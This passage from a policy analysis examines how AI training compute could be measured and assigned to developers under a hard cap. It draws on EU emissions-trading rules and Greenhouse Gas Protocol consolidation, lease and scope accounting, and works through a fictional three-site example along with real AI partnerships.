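The AI Act guidelines from the European Commission describe two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

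C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is the time they run, in seconds. H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

The architecture-based method starts from the model:

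C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes in training, counting a token again each time it is reused. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token: two for the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and four for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits large dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and it leaves out some of the extra work that very long inputs require.

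The hardware formula resembles the fuel calculation. An inspector can count chips and hours, much as a gas meter records fuel, and the peak speed comes from a published table, like a standard emission factor. Utilisation is the weak point because it depends on software, networking and breakdowns, and an outsider may have only the operator's logs as evidence. The emission factor of natural gas, by contrast, depends on the gas's chemistry and varies little between plants.

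The two methods agree fairly well when the data are good. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture-based formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a hardware-based estimate gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the results can differ by up to a factor of two. For one small language model, the Commission knew that the developer had used 370,000 hours on H100 chips, assumed 50% utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If utilisation was only 25%, the true figure was half that.

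Part of the difference can come from which operations each method counts. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. The chips perform the repeated calculations, so a hardware log may include them, but 6PD leaves them out, and the Commission doesn't require providers to count them.

Erben and colleagues list agreement between the hardware-based and architecture-based methods as one possible way to verify a declared figure. This check would resemble EU operators' comparison of chimney readings with fuel use. However, the architecture-based method gives only a total for the whole model. If a developer trains one model at three sites, only the hardware-based method can produce a figure for each, so the check cannot be made site by site.

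### Why a 30% margin is too wide for a cap

The Commission lets providers choose any estimation method and expects the result to be accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. Providers must document their assumptions, but nobody approves the method in advance. The wide margin allows for estimates that providers make before training has finished.

Under a hard cap, the same margin would leave the legality of many runs uncertain. If the limit were the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP, a run reported at 9 × 10^23 could actually have used as much as 1.17 × 10^24. A developer could be sure of complying only if it reported no more than about 7.7 × 10^23, and an inspector could be sure of a breach only if the reported figure exceeded about 1.43 × 10^24.

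EU installations face a milder problem, because an error in their reports mainly costs money. A power station that understates its emissions by 1.5% surrenders 1.5% too few allowances. Random errors also partly cancel out across thousands of sites, which can't happen with a single training run.

A cap could use the rule for leaking CO2 stores. If it allowed 5% uncertainty, a developer whose estimate was uncertain by 30% would have to add 25% to the estimate. A run estimated at 9 × 10^23 FLOP would then count as 1.125 × 10^24 and would be illegal. The developer could lower this figure by measuring more accurately. The 7% gap for Llama suggests that a developer with complete logs could get its uncertainty well below 30%, though the two estimates could share an error.

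### Alder's three sites

Alder's chips each have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and run at 40% utilisation. Site 1 has 50,000 chips, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the hardware-based formula gives:

C = 50,000 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.728 × 10^26 FLOP

Sites 2 and 3 have half as many chips and perform half as many operations.

| Site | Chips | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
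| Site 1 | 50,000 | 1.728 × 10^26 |
| Site 2 | 25,000 | 8.64 × 10^25 |
| Site 3 | 25,000 | 8.64 × 10^25 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3.456 × 10^26 |

Small errors matter at this scale. If the true utilisation were 41%, the total would rise by 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP, more than eight times the draft treaty's limit for a single run. If Alder forgot Site 3, it would report 2.592 × 10^26 FLOP. The missing operations would equal 33% of the reported figure, only just outside the Commission's margin.

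Missing logs would need stricter treatment than missing chimney readings. Site 3 could perform 2.16 × 10^24 operations a day at full speed, and performs 8.64 × 10^23 at its average utilisation of 40%. Suppose one day's log is missing and utilisation has a standard deviation of three percentage points. The EU's method for chimney readings would fill the gap at two standard deviations above the average, which is 46%, or about 9.9 × 10^23 operations. Alder could then under-report by switching off the log on a day when the chips ran at 60%. Filling every gap at the chips' peak speed would remove that incentive.

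The ledger also needs a rule for work that isn't training. The site figures include everything the chips did, but the Commission's guidelines let providers leave out tests of a finished model and experiments whose results they discard. If such work took up a tenth of the operations at Site 3, the site's training compute would be 7.776 × 10^25 FLOP. This exclusion would give Alder a reason to label as much work as possible as testing.

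EU operators face a similar choice with fuels that contain biomass, whose carbon can count as zero. They must either treat all the carbon as fossil or provide evidence for the share that qualifies. A compute ledger could likewise start with all operations at a site and subtract only those the operator can show were not training. This would also cover failed runs, much as an installation's report must include start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies.

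### What should count as a compute installation

A natural equivalent of the EU's stationary technical unit is a group of chips in one place that share a fast internal network. An inspector can find the group and count its chips, and it stays the same when its workload changes. Its size should be measured by capacity, as with the 20-megawatt threshold, so that operators know whether they need a permit before they switch on the chips. Either peak FLOP/s or the equivalent number of H100s would work as the measure.

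Extending the installation to include everything that works on the same training run would be less practical. Suppose Sites 2 and 3 train a model together. They might form a single installation under the test in Granarolo if neither could do its part without the other. But whether Site 2 can carry on alone depends on the software, and Alder could give the two sites unrelated jobs the next day, whereas boilers and pipes rarely change that fast. A permit that followed the training run would need constant amendment, so it seems better to keep measuring by physical site and add up each site's figures separately for each run and each developer.

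The adding-up rule then has to apply across sites. Site 1 has a peak speed of 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and the other two have 2.5 × 10^19 each. None would have reached the threshold of 10^20 for a single cluster in President Biden's revoked order, but together they total exactly 10^20. A threshold of 30,000 chips per site would cover Site 1 but miss the other two, which account for half of Alder's operations.

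Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point, because an owner can divide a site. Suppose the threshold were 20,000 chips and the owners of Site 3 split it into two clusters of 12,500. They then sold one to an independent cloud company, which kept renting it to Alder. If the buyer were a real business, the Granarolo judgment suggests that a court might well accept the sale, and both halves would drop out of the ledger. Adding up chip time by user would close this gap, since Alder would still be using all 25,000 chips. Operators would have to record which customer used which chips and for how long, regardless of who had to report the total.

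Such a system would bring in many small clusters, because the draft treaty's register starts at more than sixteen H100s. Detailed monitoring of every site that size would be expensive, but the EU's treatment of small emitters offers a cheaper way to keep them in the ledger. A small operator could report only its chips, their hours of use and the customer, and the authority would assume that the chips ran at peak speed. For 1,000 of Alder's chips over 100 days, this gives 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 3.456 × 10^24 at 40% utilisation. An operator that wanted the lower figure would have to keep proper logs.

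The EU can accept rough figures for small sites because a small boiler can only emit a small amount. A limit on each training run lacks this safeguard. If a developer spreads a run over several sites and the large ones bring it to 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a cluster of a few dozen chips could take it past a limit of 10^24. The light rules would therefore be safe only for small sites whose customers are not running part of the same job elsewhere.

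## Assigning sites to companies: ownership, control and leases

A limit on each developer's compute needs a rule for assigning sites' operations to developers. Companies that report emissions have the same problem, because oil fields and chemical works often have several owners, and sometimes a company runs a site without owning the largest share of it. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol lets each company choose one of three methods, called consolidation approaches.

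### The three approaches

The current rules come from the 2004 corporate standard by the World Resources Institute and the business council WBCSD. Under equity share, a company counts emissions in proportion to its stake, so a 40% owner counts 40%. Under financial control, it counts all emissions from any operation whose financial and operating policies it can direct for economic gain. Under operational control, it counts all emissions from any operation where it has full authority over operating policies, which usually means it runs the facility or holds the operating licence. The company must use the same approach at every level of its group.

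The approaches give the same result when a site's only owner also runs it, but they diverge once there are partners. A parent that owns 83% of a subsidiary counts 83% of its emissions under equity share, but all of them under financial control. If partners in a joint venture share financial control, each counts its own percentage under both of those approaches. Under operational control, the partner that runs the venture counts all of its emissions, but if the venture sets its own operating policies, no partner counts any.

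A company with a minority stake may have significant influence but not control. It then counts emissions in proportion to its stake under the equity share approach and none under the financial control approach. If it also lacks significant influence, it counts none under any approach.

WBCSD illustrates the rules with a fictional chemicals group, Holland Industries. The table shows what share of each operation's emissions Holland counts.

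| Operation | Holland's position | Equity share | Financial control | Operational control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland America | Owns 83% and runs it | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| QuickFix | Owns 43%, controls it and runs it | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Kahuna Chemicals | Owns a third, shares financial control and runs it | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| BGB | Holland America owns half, but the other partner runs it | 41.5% | 50% | 0% |
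| Nallo | Owns 56% but controls nothing | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Syntal | Owns 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Holland's share of BGB is 41.5% (83% of 50%) because it owns 83% of the company that holds half of BGB. Holland owns more of Nallo than of QuickFix, but under either form of control it counts all of QuickFix's emissions and none of Nallo's.

Equity share gives the fullest picture of a company's financial risk, since an owner may have to help pay for emissions at a site it doesn't run. BP used it in the early 2000s and had to get data from the partners that operated its ventures, or estimate the emissions itself. Shell chose operational control, partly because a minority partner with a veto can prevent a majority owner from running a venture. A company can also hold managers responsible only for what they control. But an auditor may struggle to confirm that a list of operated sites is complete, because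 the company's financial records contain no matching list.

If two partners choose different approaches, both may count the same emissions. WBCSD accepts this double counting in voluntary reports as long as companies disclose their approach, but considers it unacceptable in trading schemes and some mandatory programmes. It expects governments to regulate the operator, since the operator is usually the company that has to comply. The EU's trading system already regulates operators.

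### The draft revision

A working group of 58 people from companies, governments, universities and NGOs began revising the standard in 2024. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), a progress report from December, the group has provisionally concluded that it would drop equity share, recommend financial control and keep operational control as an option.

Removing the equity share approach would affect few companies. Only 2% of those that publicly disclosed emissions in 2023 through CDP, an environmental reporting organisation, had used it. The group expects the removal to make companies' figures simpler and easier to compare.

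The draft also redefines financial control to cover whatever a company consolidates (merges in full) in its financial statements, under whichever accounting standard it already uses. An investor could then compare a company's emissions with its revenue, knowing that both figures cover the same businesses. The group kept operational control because other reporting programmes have different requirements, and because the financial boundary sometimes leaves out a large part of the emissions that a company manages. In that case, the company should report the missing emissions separately from its main total.

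A company would have operational control if it had the power or practical ability to direct an operation's policies, processes or daily activities, particularly those that affect emissions. It would no longer need "full authority". If several parties were involved, the one with the most power to direct the operation would count all of the operation's emissions.

The protocol's standards board supported the package by 11 votes to none in an informal poll, though five members wanted small edits. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 2, Meeting #12* (2026) records more doubts in the working group. One member thought the extra reporting would add complexity and make progress towards targets harder to follow. Another pointed out that a company can prove ownership with documents but has no equivalent proof of operational control. A third described sites where one party sets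 the policies and another manages the daily work. The protocol's staff replied that all the parties at such a site need to use the same approach "to avoid double counting or no counting of emissions", but the December draft leaves the choice of approach to each company.

The draft could also create a gap in the reporting of joint ventures. Under the 2004 rules, partners with joint financial control of a venture each count their share of its emissions as direct. Under the draft, a partner that records only its share of the venture's profit, without consolidating the venture, would move those emissions to Scope 3, the category for the rest of its value chain. Two equal partners may both account for a venture this way, in which case neither would report its emissions as direct.

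### Leased assets

Leases separate ownership from use. A company that rents a delivery van decides how much fuel the van burns, while the owner may never drive it. Under the 2004 standard, how a company treats leased assets depends on which consolidation approach it has chosen. The working group has been trying to agree on a replacement.

Accountants now ask whether a contract gives the customer a "right of use". The customer has this right if it gets substantially all the economic benefit from using an identified asset and can direct how the asset is used. It then normally records the right as an asset on its balance sheet and the rent it owes as a debt. It can leave out leases of up to 12 months and leases of cheap items such as office equipment.

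GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #7* (2026), the slides for a meeting in July 2026, set out three options:

- **Balance sheet:** the company that records the asset on its balance sheet counts the emissions in Scopes 1 and 2, which cover direct emissions and purchased energy. The other company counts them in Scope 3.
- **Right of use:** the company with the right to use the asset counts the emissions in Scopes 1 and 2, even if the lease is too short to appear on its balance sheet.
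- **Mixed:** companies that report by financial control follow the balance sheet, and companies that report by operational control follow the right of use.

Following the balance sheet would keep emissions accounts in line with financial accounts, but it could leave out equipment on short leases. A mining company might power a remote site with diesel generators that it rents for a few months. These emit as much as generators on a ten-year lease, but the company's direct figure would leave them out. The option could also count some emissions twice. Under an ordinary operating lease, the owner keeps a building on its balance sheet and the tenant records the right to use it as an asset, so both companies could report the building's emissions.

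The right-of-use option matches the EU's sustainability reporting rules, under which the tenant reports the effects of using a leased asset as part of its own operations. Its main drawback is that emissions reports would no longer match financial reports, especially for leasing companies. The mixed option is consistent with the purpose of each consolidation approach, but companies could choose whichever approach gave them the lower figure.

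The 42 members who took part in the vote at the meeting split almost evenly, with 13 choosing the balance sheet, 9 the right of use and 12 the mixed option, and 8 abstaining, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #7* (2026). Several worried that emissions would move from Scopes 1 and 2 into Scope 3, which gets less scrutiny. One warned that a company could report lower direct emissions by leasing equipment instead of owning it, without changing the emissions themselves. The protocol's staff acknowledged this as a disadvantage of relying on the balance sheet.

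Further votes didn't settle the matter. With later survey responses included, the mixed option led with 16 votes, followed by the balance sheet with 14 and the right of use with 11. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #8* (2026) show that when members ranked the options at the August meeting, the right of use received the most first places and the mixed option the most last places. A task force was due to bring a final proposal to the group in the autumn.

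The new rules, which will replace those of 2004, are not due until late 2028. The December progress report scheduled a public consultation for mid-2026 and a final standard by the end of 2027. At the end of July 2026, the protocol combined its separate corporate standards into a single project, and it expects to publish the result jointly with ISO, the international standards body. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) schedules the consultation for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the fourth quarter of 2028. ISO's members must also approve the text by a two-thirds majority.

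### Alder and Birch under a cap

Suppose a law limits each company to 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training a year, and Alder's 100 days are the only training either company is involved in. The three sites perform 3.456 × 10^26 FLOP, all for Alder.

Under equity share, Alder counts all of Site 1 and 40% of Site 3:

1.728 × 10^26 + 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^25 = 2.07 × 10^26 FLOP

Birch counts all of Site 2 and 60% of Site 3, which comes to 1.38 × 10^26. Under financial control, Alder counts only Site 1, and Birch counts Sites 2 and 3 if it controls the Site 3 venture and Site 2 stays off Alder's balance sheet. Each company's total is then 1.728 × 10^26. If operational control belongs to whoever directs the jobs, Alder counts everything under that approach.

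| Approach | Alder | Birch | Total | Over the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use equity share | 2.07 × 10^26 | 1.38 × 10^26 | 3.456 × 10^26 | Neither |
| Both use financial control | 1.728 × 10^26 | 1.728 × 10^26 | 3.456 × 10^26 | Neither |
| Both use operational control | 3.456 × 10^26 | 0 | 3.456 × 10^26 | Alder, by 15% |
| Alder financial, Birch operational | 1.728 × 10^26 | 0 | 1.728 × 10^26 | Neither |
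| Alder operational, Birch financial | 3.456 × 10^26 | 1.728 × 10^26 | 5.184 × 10^26 | Alder, by 15% |

Alder and Birch can both report honestly and still omit half of the compute or count it twice. If Alder uses financial control and Birch uses operational control, neither counts Sites 2 and 3, which account for half of the compute. Alder leaves them out because it doesn't control them financially, and Birch leaves them out because it doesn't direct the jobs. If the companies swap methods, both count those sites.

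The first two rows of the table are a bigger problem for a cap. The totals are correct and nothing has been counted twice, yet Alder has used 15% more compute than the law allows and neither company is in breach. Under financial control, Alder could also rent any number of other sites on short contracts without getting closer to its limit. It could move Site 1 into a venture that another company controlled, keep training there and report nothing.

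The financial control figures also depend on details unrelated to training. If Alder and Birch shared control of Site 3, the 2004 rules would split it 40 to 60, as equity share does. Under the December draft, if neither partner consolidated the venture, Site 3 would drop out of both companies' direct figures, and a quarter of the compute would be missing.

Alder's total also depends on the terms of its contract for Site 2. If Alder rents the site for only the 100 days, it can leave the lease off its balance sheet. A 13-month lease would go on the balance sheet, and under the balance-sheet option Alder's total would rise to 2.592 × 10^26, even though the chips had done the same work. The right-of-use option would assign Site 2 to Alder in both cases, but only if the contract was a lease, which requires an identified asset. If Birch promised Alder 25,000 chips and kept a genuine right to move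 the jobs between its data centres, accountants would probably treat the contract as a service. Much of cloud computing works this way, so a rule that relied on leases would miss a lot of rented compute.

Operational control assigns Site 2 correctly only because of how the law defines it. Birch runs the building, maintains the machines and may well hold the operating licence, so a regulator who followed the 2004 wording might assign the site to Birch. The test in the December draft is who can direct the activities that affect emissions. An equivalent test for compute would be who decides which jobs the chips run and for how long. The judges in Granarolo reasoned similarly when they found that E.ON controlled a heating unit because it could raise or cut production.

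### Three AI partnerships

Real AI companies have arrangements at least as complicated as Alder's. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses but doesn't consolidate the company. If OpenAI trains a model in a data centre that Microsoft owns, Microsoft counts all the operations and OpenAI counts none, under both equity share and financial control. If OpenAI trains at a site of its own, Microsoft counts 27% of the operations under equity share and none under financial control. OpenAI counts all the operations in both cases only if the rule assigns them to whoever directs the jobs.

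Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%. In October 2025, Meta agreed to lease the whole campus as the buildings are completed, for an initial four years with options to extend. It also promised the venture a capped payment if Meta leaves within the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value. Meta doesn't consolidate the venture in its financial statements.

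Meta would count 20% of the campus under equity share. Under financial control it would count none, unless the lease brought the campus back into its accounts, which a four-year lease should do under either the balance-sheet or the right-of-use option. The Blue Owl funds might not count the campus either, because many investment funds record their holdings at market value instead of consolidating them. The working group has provisionally decided that emissions accounts should follow that treatment. According to GHG Protocol, one member objected that this could move emissions out of the direct categories.

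Hyperion also shows why a compute ledger needs a rule for whether to assign operations by ownership of the building or of the chips. The venture's $27 billion budget covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, so Meta will presumably own the chips. Under equity share, Meta would then be assigned 20% of the operations based on the building and 100% based on the chips. Chip ownership is the better basis because the chips perform the operations.

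OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced the Stargate data-centre programme in January 2025. The announcement gave SoftBank "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility". If those phrases matched the accounting terms, SoftBank would have financial control and OpenAI operational control. SoftBank could then report by operational control and OpenAI by financial control, and neither would count Stargate's data centres.

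According to press reports from 2025, the developer Crusoe and its investors own the buildings at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, while Oracle leases them for 15 years, installs the chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. A rule that assigned operations to the tenant would assign them to Oracle, not to OpenAI, the end user. When a member of the working group asked about assets with an owner, a leaseholder and a separate end user, the protocol's staff put the question off until the group had agreed on a general approach.

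### Affiliates and partners

A company could also stay under a cap by dividing its training between several legal entities. Laws often deal with this by counting affiliates together. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, two people or organizations are affiliates if one controls the other or the same party controls both, directly or through intermediaries. The law places extra duties on a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

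The law adds affiliates' revenue together but counts compute by model, whoever owns the chips. If Alder trained a single model at its three sites, that model would pass the 10^26 threshold however the companies divided the sites. A cap on each company's yearly compute could use the law's definition of an affiliate to add the compute of Alder's subsidiaries to Alder's own. It would not normally add Birch's, because neither company controls the other. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI would not make OpenAI its affiliate either, unless Microsoft had some other means of control.

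*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses a broader definition. A developer is the entity that creates a model, and it can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. The paper also counts compute that a developer obtains through purchases and partnerships, so the compute counts whether the developer owns or rents the site.

Casper and colleagues' definition is meant to stop companies from splitting the work on one model. Suppose Birch directed the first half of the training at Sites 2 and 3, then published the half-trained model for anyone to download, and Alder finished it at Site 1. Casper and colleagues exempt openly available resources because records of how others produced them are often poor. Without a further rule, Alder would therefore count only its own 1.728 × 10^26 operations. Birch would have the same total,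 and both would be under the cap. Under SB 53's affiliate test they would remain two companies, but if they had a formal agreement to build the model together, Casper and colleagues would treat them as one developer with 3.456 × 10^26 operations.

Treating partners as one developer also removes the need to divide their operations, since the combined figure is the same however they share the sites. But the definition depends on a formal agreement, so partners could avoid the cap by not signing one. A law that merged every pair of partners for all purposes could also treat much of the industry as a single developer, since OpenAI has agreements with Microsoft, Oracle and SoftBank, each of which works with other AI companies. Combining partners only for the models they develop together would be safer.

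### The best rule for a cap

A cap on developers should use operational control, defined by who directs the jobs. The developer sets the size of a run and can stop it, so it is the company that can keep within the limit. Ownership stakes and lease terms show who bears a data centre's financial risk, but a developer can change them without training any less.

The law should require every company to use the same approach. The protocol can offer options because its reports are mainly for disclosure, and a reader can allow for the differences. But when an authority enforces a cap, if companies use different approaches, some compute will go uncounted, as it does between Alder and Birch. The authority should add together the compute of companies under common control and treat partners working on the same model as one developer.

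Birch should still have to report its customers' use of its chips, because Alder has a reason to understate its own figures. Birch's report would list the operations at Sites 2 and 3 under Alder's name, without counting them towards Birch's limit. Where a company resells computing, as Oracle does at Abilene, the record has to identify the chips' final user.

Some cases will remain unclear. In some cloud services, the customer supplies data and the provider's software trains the model, so both direct part of the job. Other customers may hide behind shell companies. One possible default is to count operations against the provider's own limit unless it can name the customer that ordered them, which would give providers a good reason to find out. If Birch couldn't show who had used Site 2, for example, it would have to count 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP as its own.

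## Separating direct, purchased and upstream activity: Scopes 1, 2 and 3

A rule that assigns computing operations to whoever directs the jobs covers the training a developer runs itself but leaves out earlier work the developer builds on, such as text generated by another AI model. Counting only a company's direct emissions would leave a similar gap, because a company that burns no fuel can still buy a lot of electricity and steel. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol fills this gap by sorting a company's emissions into three scopes.

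### One tonne in three accounts

Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources that a company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its value chain, upstream (making the things it buys) and downstream (mainly the use and disposal of the things it sells).

Suppose a power plant emits 1,000 tonnes of CO2e in a year and sells all its electricity to a factory that makes car doors. The factory emits another 200 tonnes from its own boilers and sells all the doors to a car maker, which emits 50 tonnes while fitting them. If Scope 3 includes only upstream emissions, the companies report these figures in tonnes:

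| Company | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Factory | 200 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Car maker | 50 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,250 |
| Sum | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 3,450 |

The power plant's 1,000 tonnes are direct emissions for the plant and indirect emissions for the other two companies. Together the three report 3,450 tonnes, although they emitted only 1,250. Adding up the Scope 1 column gives the right total, provided the companies draw their boundaries in the same way. Including downstream emissions would raise the sum further, since the factory would also report the car maker's 50 tonnes.

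The protocol's designers intended this overlap. The World Resources Institute's *E-Ledgers vs. GHG Protocol Approaches to Emissions Reporting*, a defence of the protocol by one of its founding bodies, gives the example of a delivery truck. The delivery company can plan better routes, the manufacturer can build a more efficient truck, and the energy supplier can switch to a cleaner source. All three can reduce the truck's emissions, so all three count them. Each company counts a tonne only once in its own inventory, so the overlap becomes an error only when someone adds the inventories together.

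### Why the EU charges only for direct emissions

The EU's trading system has to add companies' figures together, because one allowance permits one tonne. If the three companies had to surrender allowances for every scope, they would need 3,450 allowances for 1,250 tonnes. The number would also depend on ownership. If the factory bought the power plant, the merged company would report 1,200 tonnes and the car maker 1,250, so together they would need 2,450 allowances, 1,000 fewer than before, for the same pollution.

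The EU avoids both problems by charging only the operator of the installation that releases the gas. That operator also has the fuel meter, while the car maker would have to rely on its suppliers' figures. At €80 per allowance, the power plant pays €80,000 for its 1,000 tonnes and can recover at least part of this by charging more for electricity. The factory surrenders no allowances for the electricity it buys, but the higher price gives it a reason to use less.

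### How much a company may leave out

Under the 2004 corporate standard, Scope 3 is optional, and a company can leave out any source of emissions if it discloses and justifies the omission. The December 2025 draft from GHG Protocol would make Scope 3 compulsory and let a company leave out at most 1% of its Scope 1 emissions, 1% of Scope 2 and 5% of the Scope 3 emissions that the standard requires. A separate working group was still reviewing the Scope 2 limit. The standards board had yet to consider a proposal to let some small companies report only their three most relevant Scope 3 categories.

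To show that an omission is small enough, a company would have to estimate its total emissions, by any method it liked. The working group objected to requiring companies to publish the whole estimate because, if the standard demanded 100%, an auditor who found any missing source, however tiny, would have to conclude that the company had broken it. Most companies that disclosed exclusions to CDP had already been using a 1% limit for Scopes 1 and 2.

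In the example, the factory could leave out 2 tonnes of its Scope 1 emissions and 10 tonnes of its Scope 2 emissions. The car maker could leave out 60 tonnes of Scope 3 emissions, which is more than all its direct emissions. Scope 3 figures also tend to be rougher, because companies often use industry averages instead of suppliers' own data. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) would therefore make companies separate their Scope 3 figures by type of data. If companies have had any of these figures checked, they would also have to say whether the checks were full or partial.

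A percentage limit on exclusions would work badly for a compute cap. Alder's three sites perform 3.456 × 10^26 FLOP, so a 1% limit would let it omit 3.456 × 10^24, over three times the draft treaty's ceiling for a single run. Erben and colleagues suggest a much looser rule for the EU's threshold: developers need not track minor techniques in detail if those techniques together use less than 20% of a model's training compute. For a model that used all of Alder's compute, that is up to 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. They chose 20% because the two standard estimates of training compute differ by about that much even after averaging. That is reasonable for a threshold that sorts models by order of magnitude, but a cap would need an exclusion limit in FLOP.

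### Own, rented and upstream compute

The three scopes have rough equivalents in AI training:

| Scope | Emissions | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuel burned at the company's own sites | Operations on the developer's own chips |
| 2 | Purchased electricity | Operations on rented chips |
| 3 (upstream) | Purchased materials | Earlier operations behind purchased models, teacher models and synthetic data |

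Synthetic data is training data, usually text, that an AI model generates. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, which can give a small model some of the abilities of a much larger one.

This mapping would put Site 1 in Alder's Scope 1 and Site 2 in its Scope 2, but a compute ledger doesn't need a Scope 2. A factory that buys electricity decides how much to use, but it doesn't operate the power plant or choose its fuel, even if it buys certificates for renewable power. A developer that rents chips, however, directs the whole run, so Site 2 belongs with Alder's direct compute.

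Some purchases of synthetic data are also close to renting. If Alder pays another company to run a teacher model on Alder's prompts, Alder decides what the chips produce, even though it has no access to them. Those operations should count as Alder's own. A ready-made dataset is different, because someone else decided to generate it, perhaps years earlier.

Upstream compute resembles Scope 3 more closely, but differs in two important ways. The emissions from making steel warm the planet whatever the buyer does with it, whereas the operations that went into a teacher model matter for a student model only if they make the student more capable. A teacher can also train any number of students without being used up, unlike steel, which goes into one car.

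### Three rules for synthetic data and teachers

Suppose a developer trains a student with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The training text comes from the developer's own unpublished teacher, which used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate it. Training the teacher took 2 × 10^26. Three sets of accounting rules give very different totals for the student:

| Activity | FLOP | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
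|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 9 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | 4 × 10^24 | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10^26 | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| **Total** | | **9 × 10^24** | **1.3 × 10^25** | **2.13 × 10^26** |

The student falls just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP under the first rule, just above it under the second and far above it under the third.

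Erben and colleagues count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. The researchers count both because the games reflected the model's skill at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

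Ordinary synthetic text fails both tests, because a developer can store it and train other models on it. Erben and colleagues treat it like text written by people, because it is hard to tell how much of a dataset is synthetic or which model generated it. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that hadn't disclosed their compute. Erben and colleagues also don't want to favour companies that buy synthetic data over those that generate their own. They acknowledge a tension with the AI Act, whose recital 111 counts synthetic data generation towards training compute.

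Their result can depend on the form of the teacher's output. If the teacher scores possible next words for the student during training, they count the compute used to produce those scores, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If producing the scores took the 4 × 10^24 FLOP in the example, their total would match the Commission's.

The European Commission follows the recital and counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a teacher model generates 100 answers and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The guidelines exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data and to train the teacher. But if a developer builds a new model from the teacher's parameters, the compute used to produce those parameters counts. Starting from the teacher's parameters could therefore add 2 × 10^26 FLOP to the developer's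 total, while training on its answers could add only 4 × 10^24. Publishing the synthetic text could reduce the student's total to 9 × 10^24.

Casper and colleagues call the omission of teacher models the "distillation loophole". They cite DeepSeek, whose V3 model learned partly from its more powerful R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 left out the cost of training R1. Their rule counts everything the developer spent upstream but exempts resources that anyone can get for free. To stop developers from publishing a component just to exempt it, they suggest that regulators still count anything the developer released within about six months before the project began.

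Erben and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that a student model's own training compute can be a poor guide to its abilities. Training on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%, for about 2% more compute. This was one narrow test, but it shows how much a small model can gain from data that another model generated.

Casper and colleagues' rule works best for a threshold that applies to each model separately. Several students can count the same teacher's compute without causing an error, because nobody needs to add up their totals. But the rule can also cover harmless models. A tiny student that learned from a few thousand of the teacher's answers would still have a total that starts at 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the AI Act, its provider could argue that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. A hard limit on each model would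 need a similar exception.

A cap on a developer's yearly compute is more like the EU's trading system, since each operation should count once. The developer should count the teacher's training in the year it took place. If it then trained ten students and counted the teacher in each, 2 × 10^26 FLOP would appear as 2 × 10^27 in the students' totals alone. The developer should still count generating synthetic data, because its chips do that work and no other entry covers it.

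### Passing emissions on with the product

Robert Kaplan of Harvard Business School and Karthik Ramanna of Oxford University have proposed a way to follow emissions through a supply chain without counting them twice. They argued in ProMarket (2021) that most companies either ignore indirect emissions or make up figures for them. *Accounting for Climate Change* (2021) introduced their alternative, in which each company passes its emissions on to the customer along with the product. They called these emissions E-liabilities and now call the system E-ledgers.

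A company's balance works like an inventory of goods:

closing balance = opening balance + purchased emissions + direct emissions − emissions in products sold

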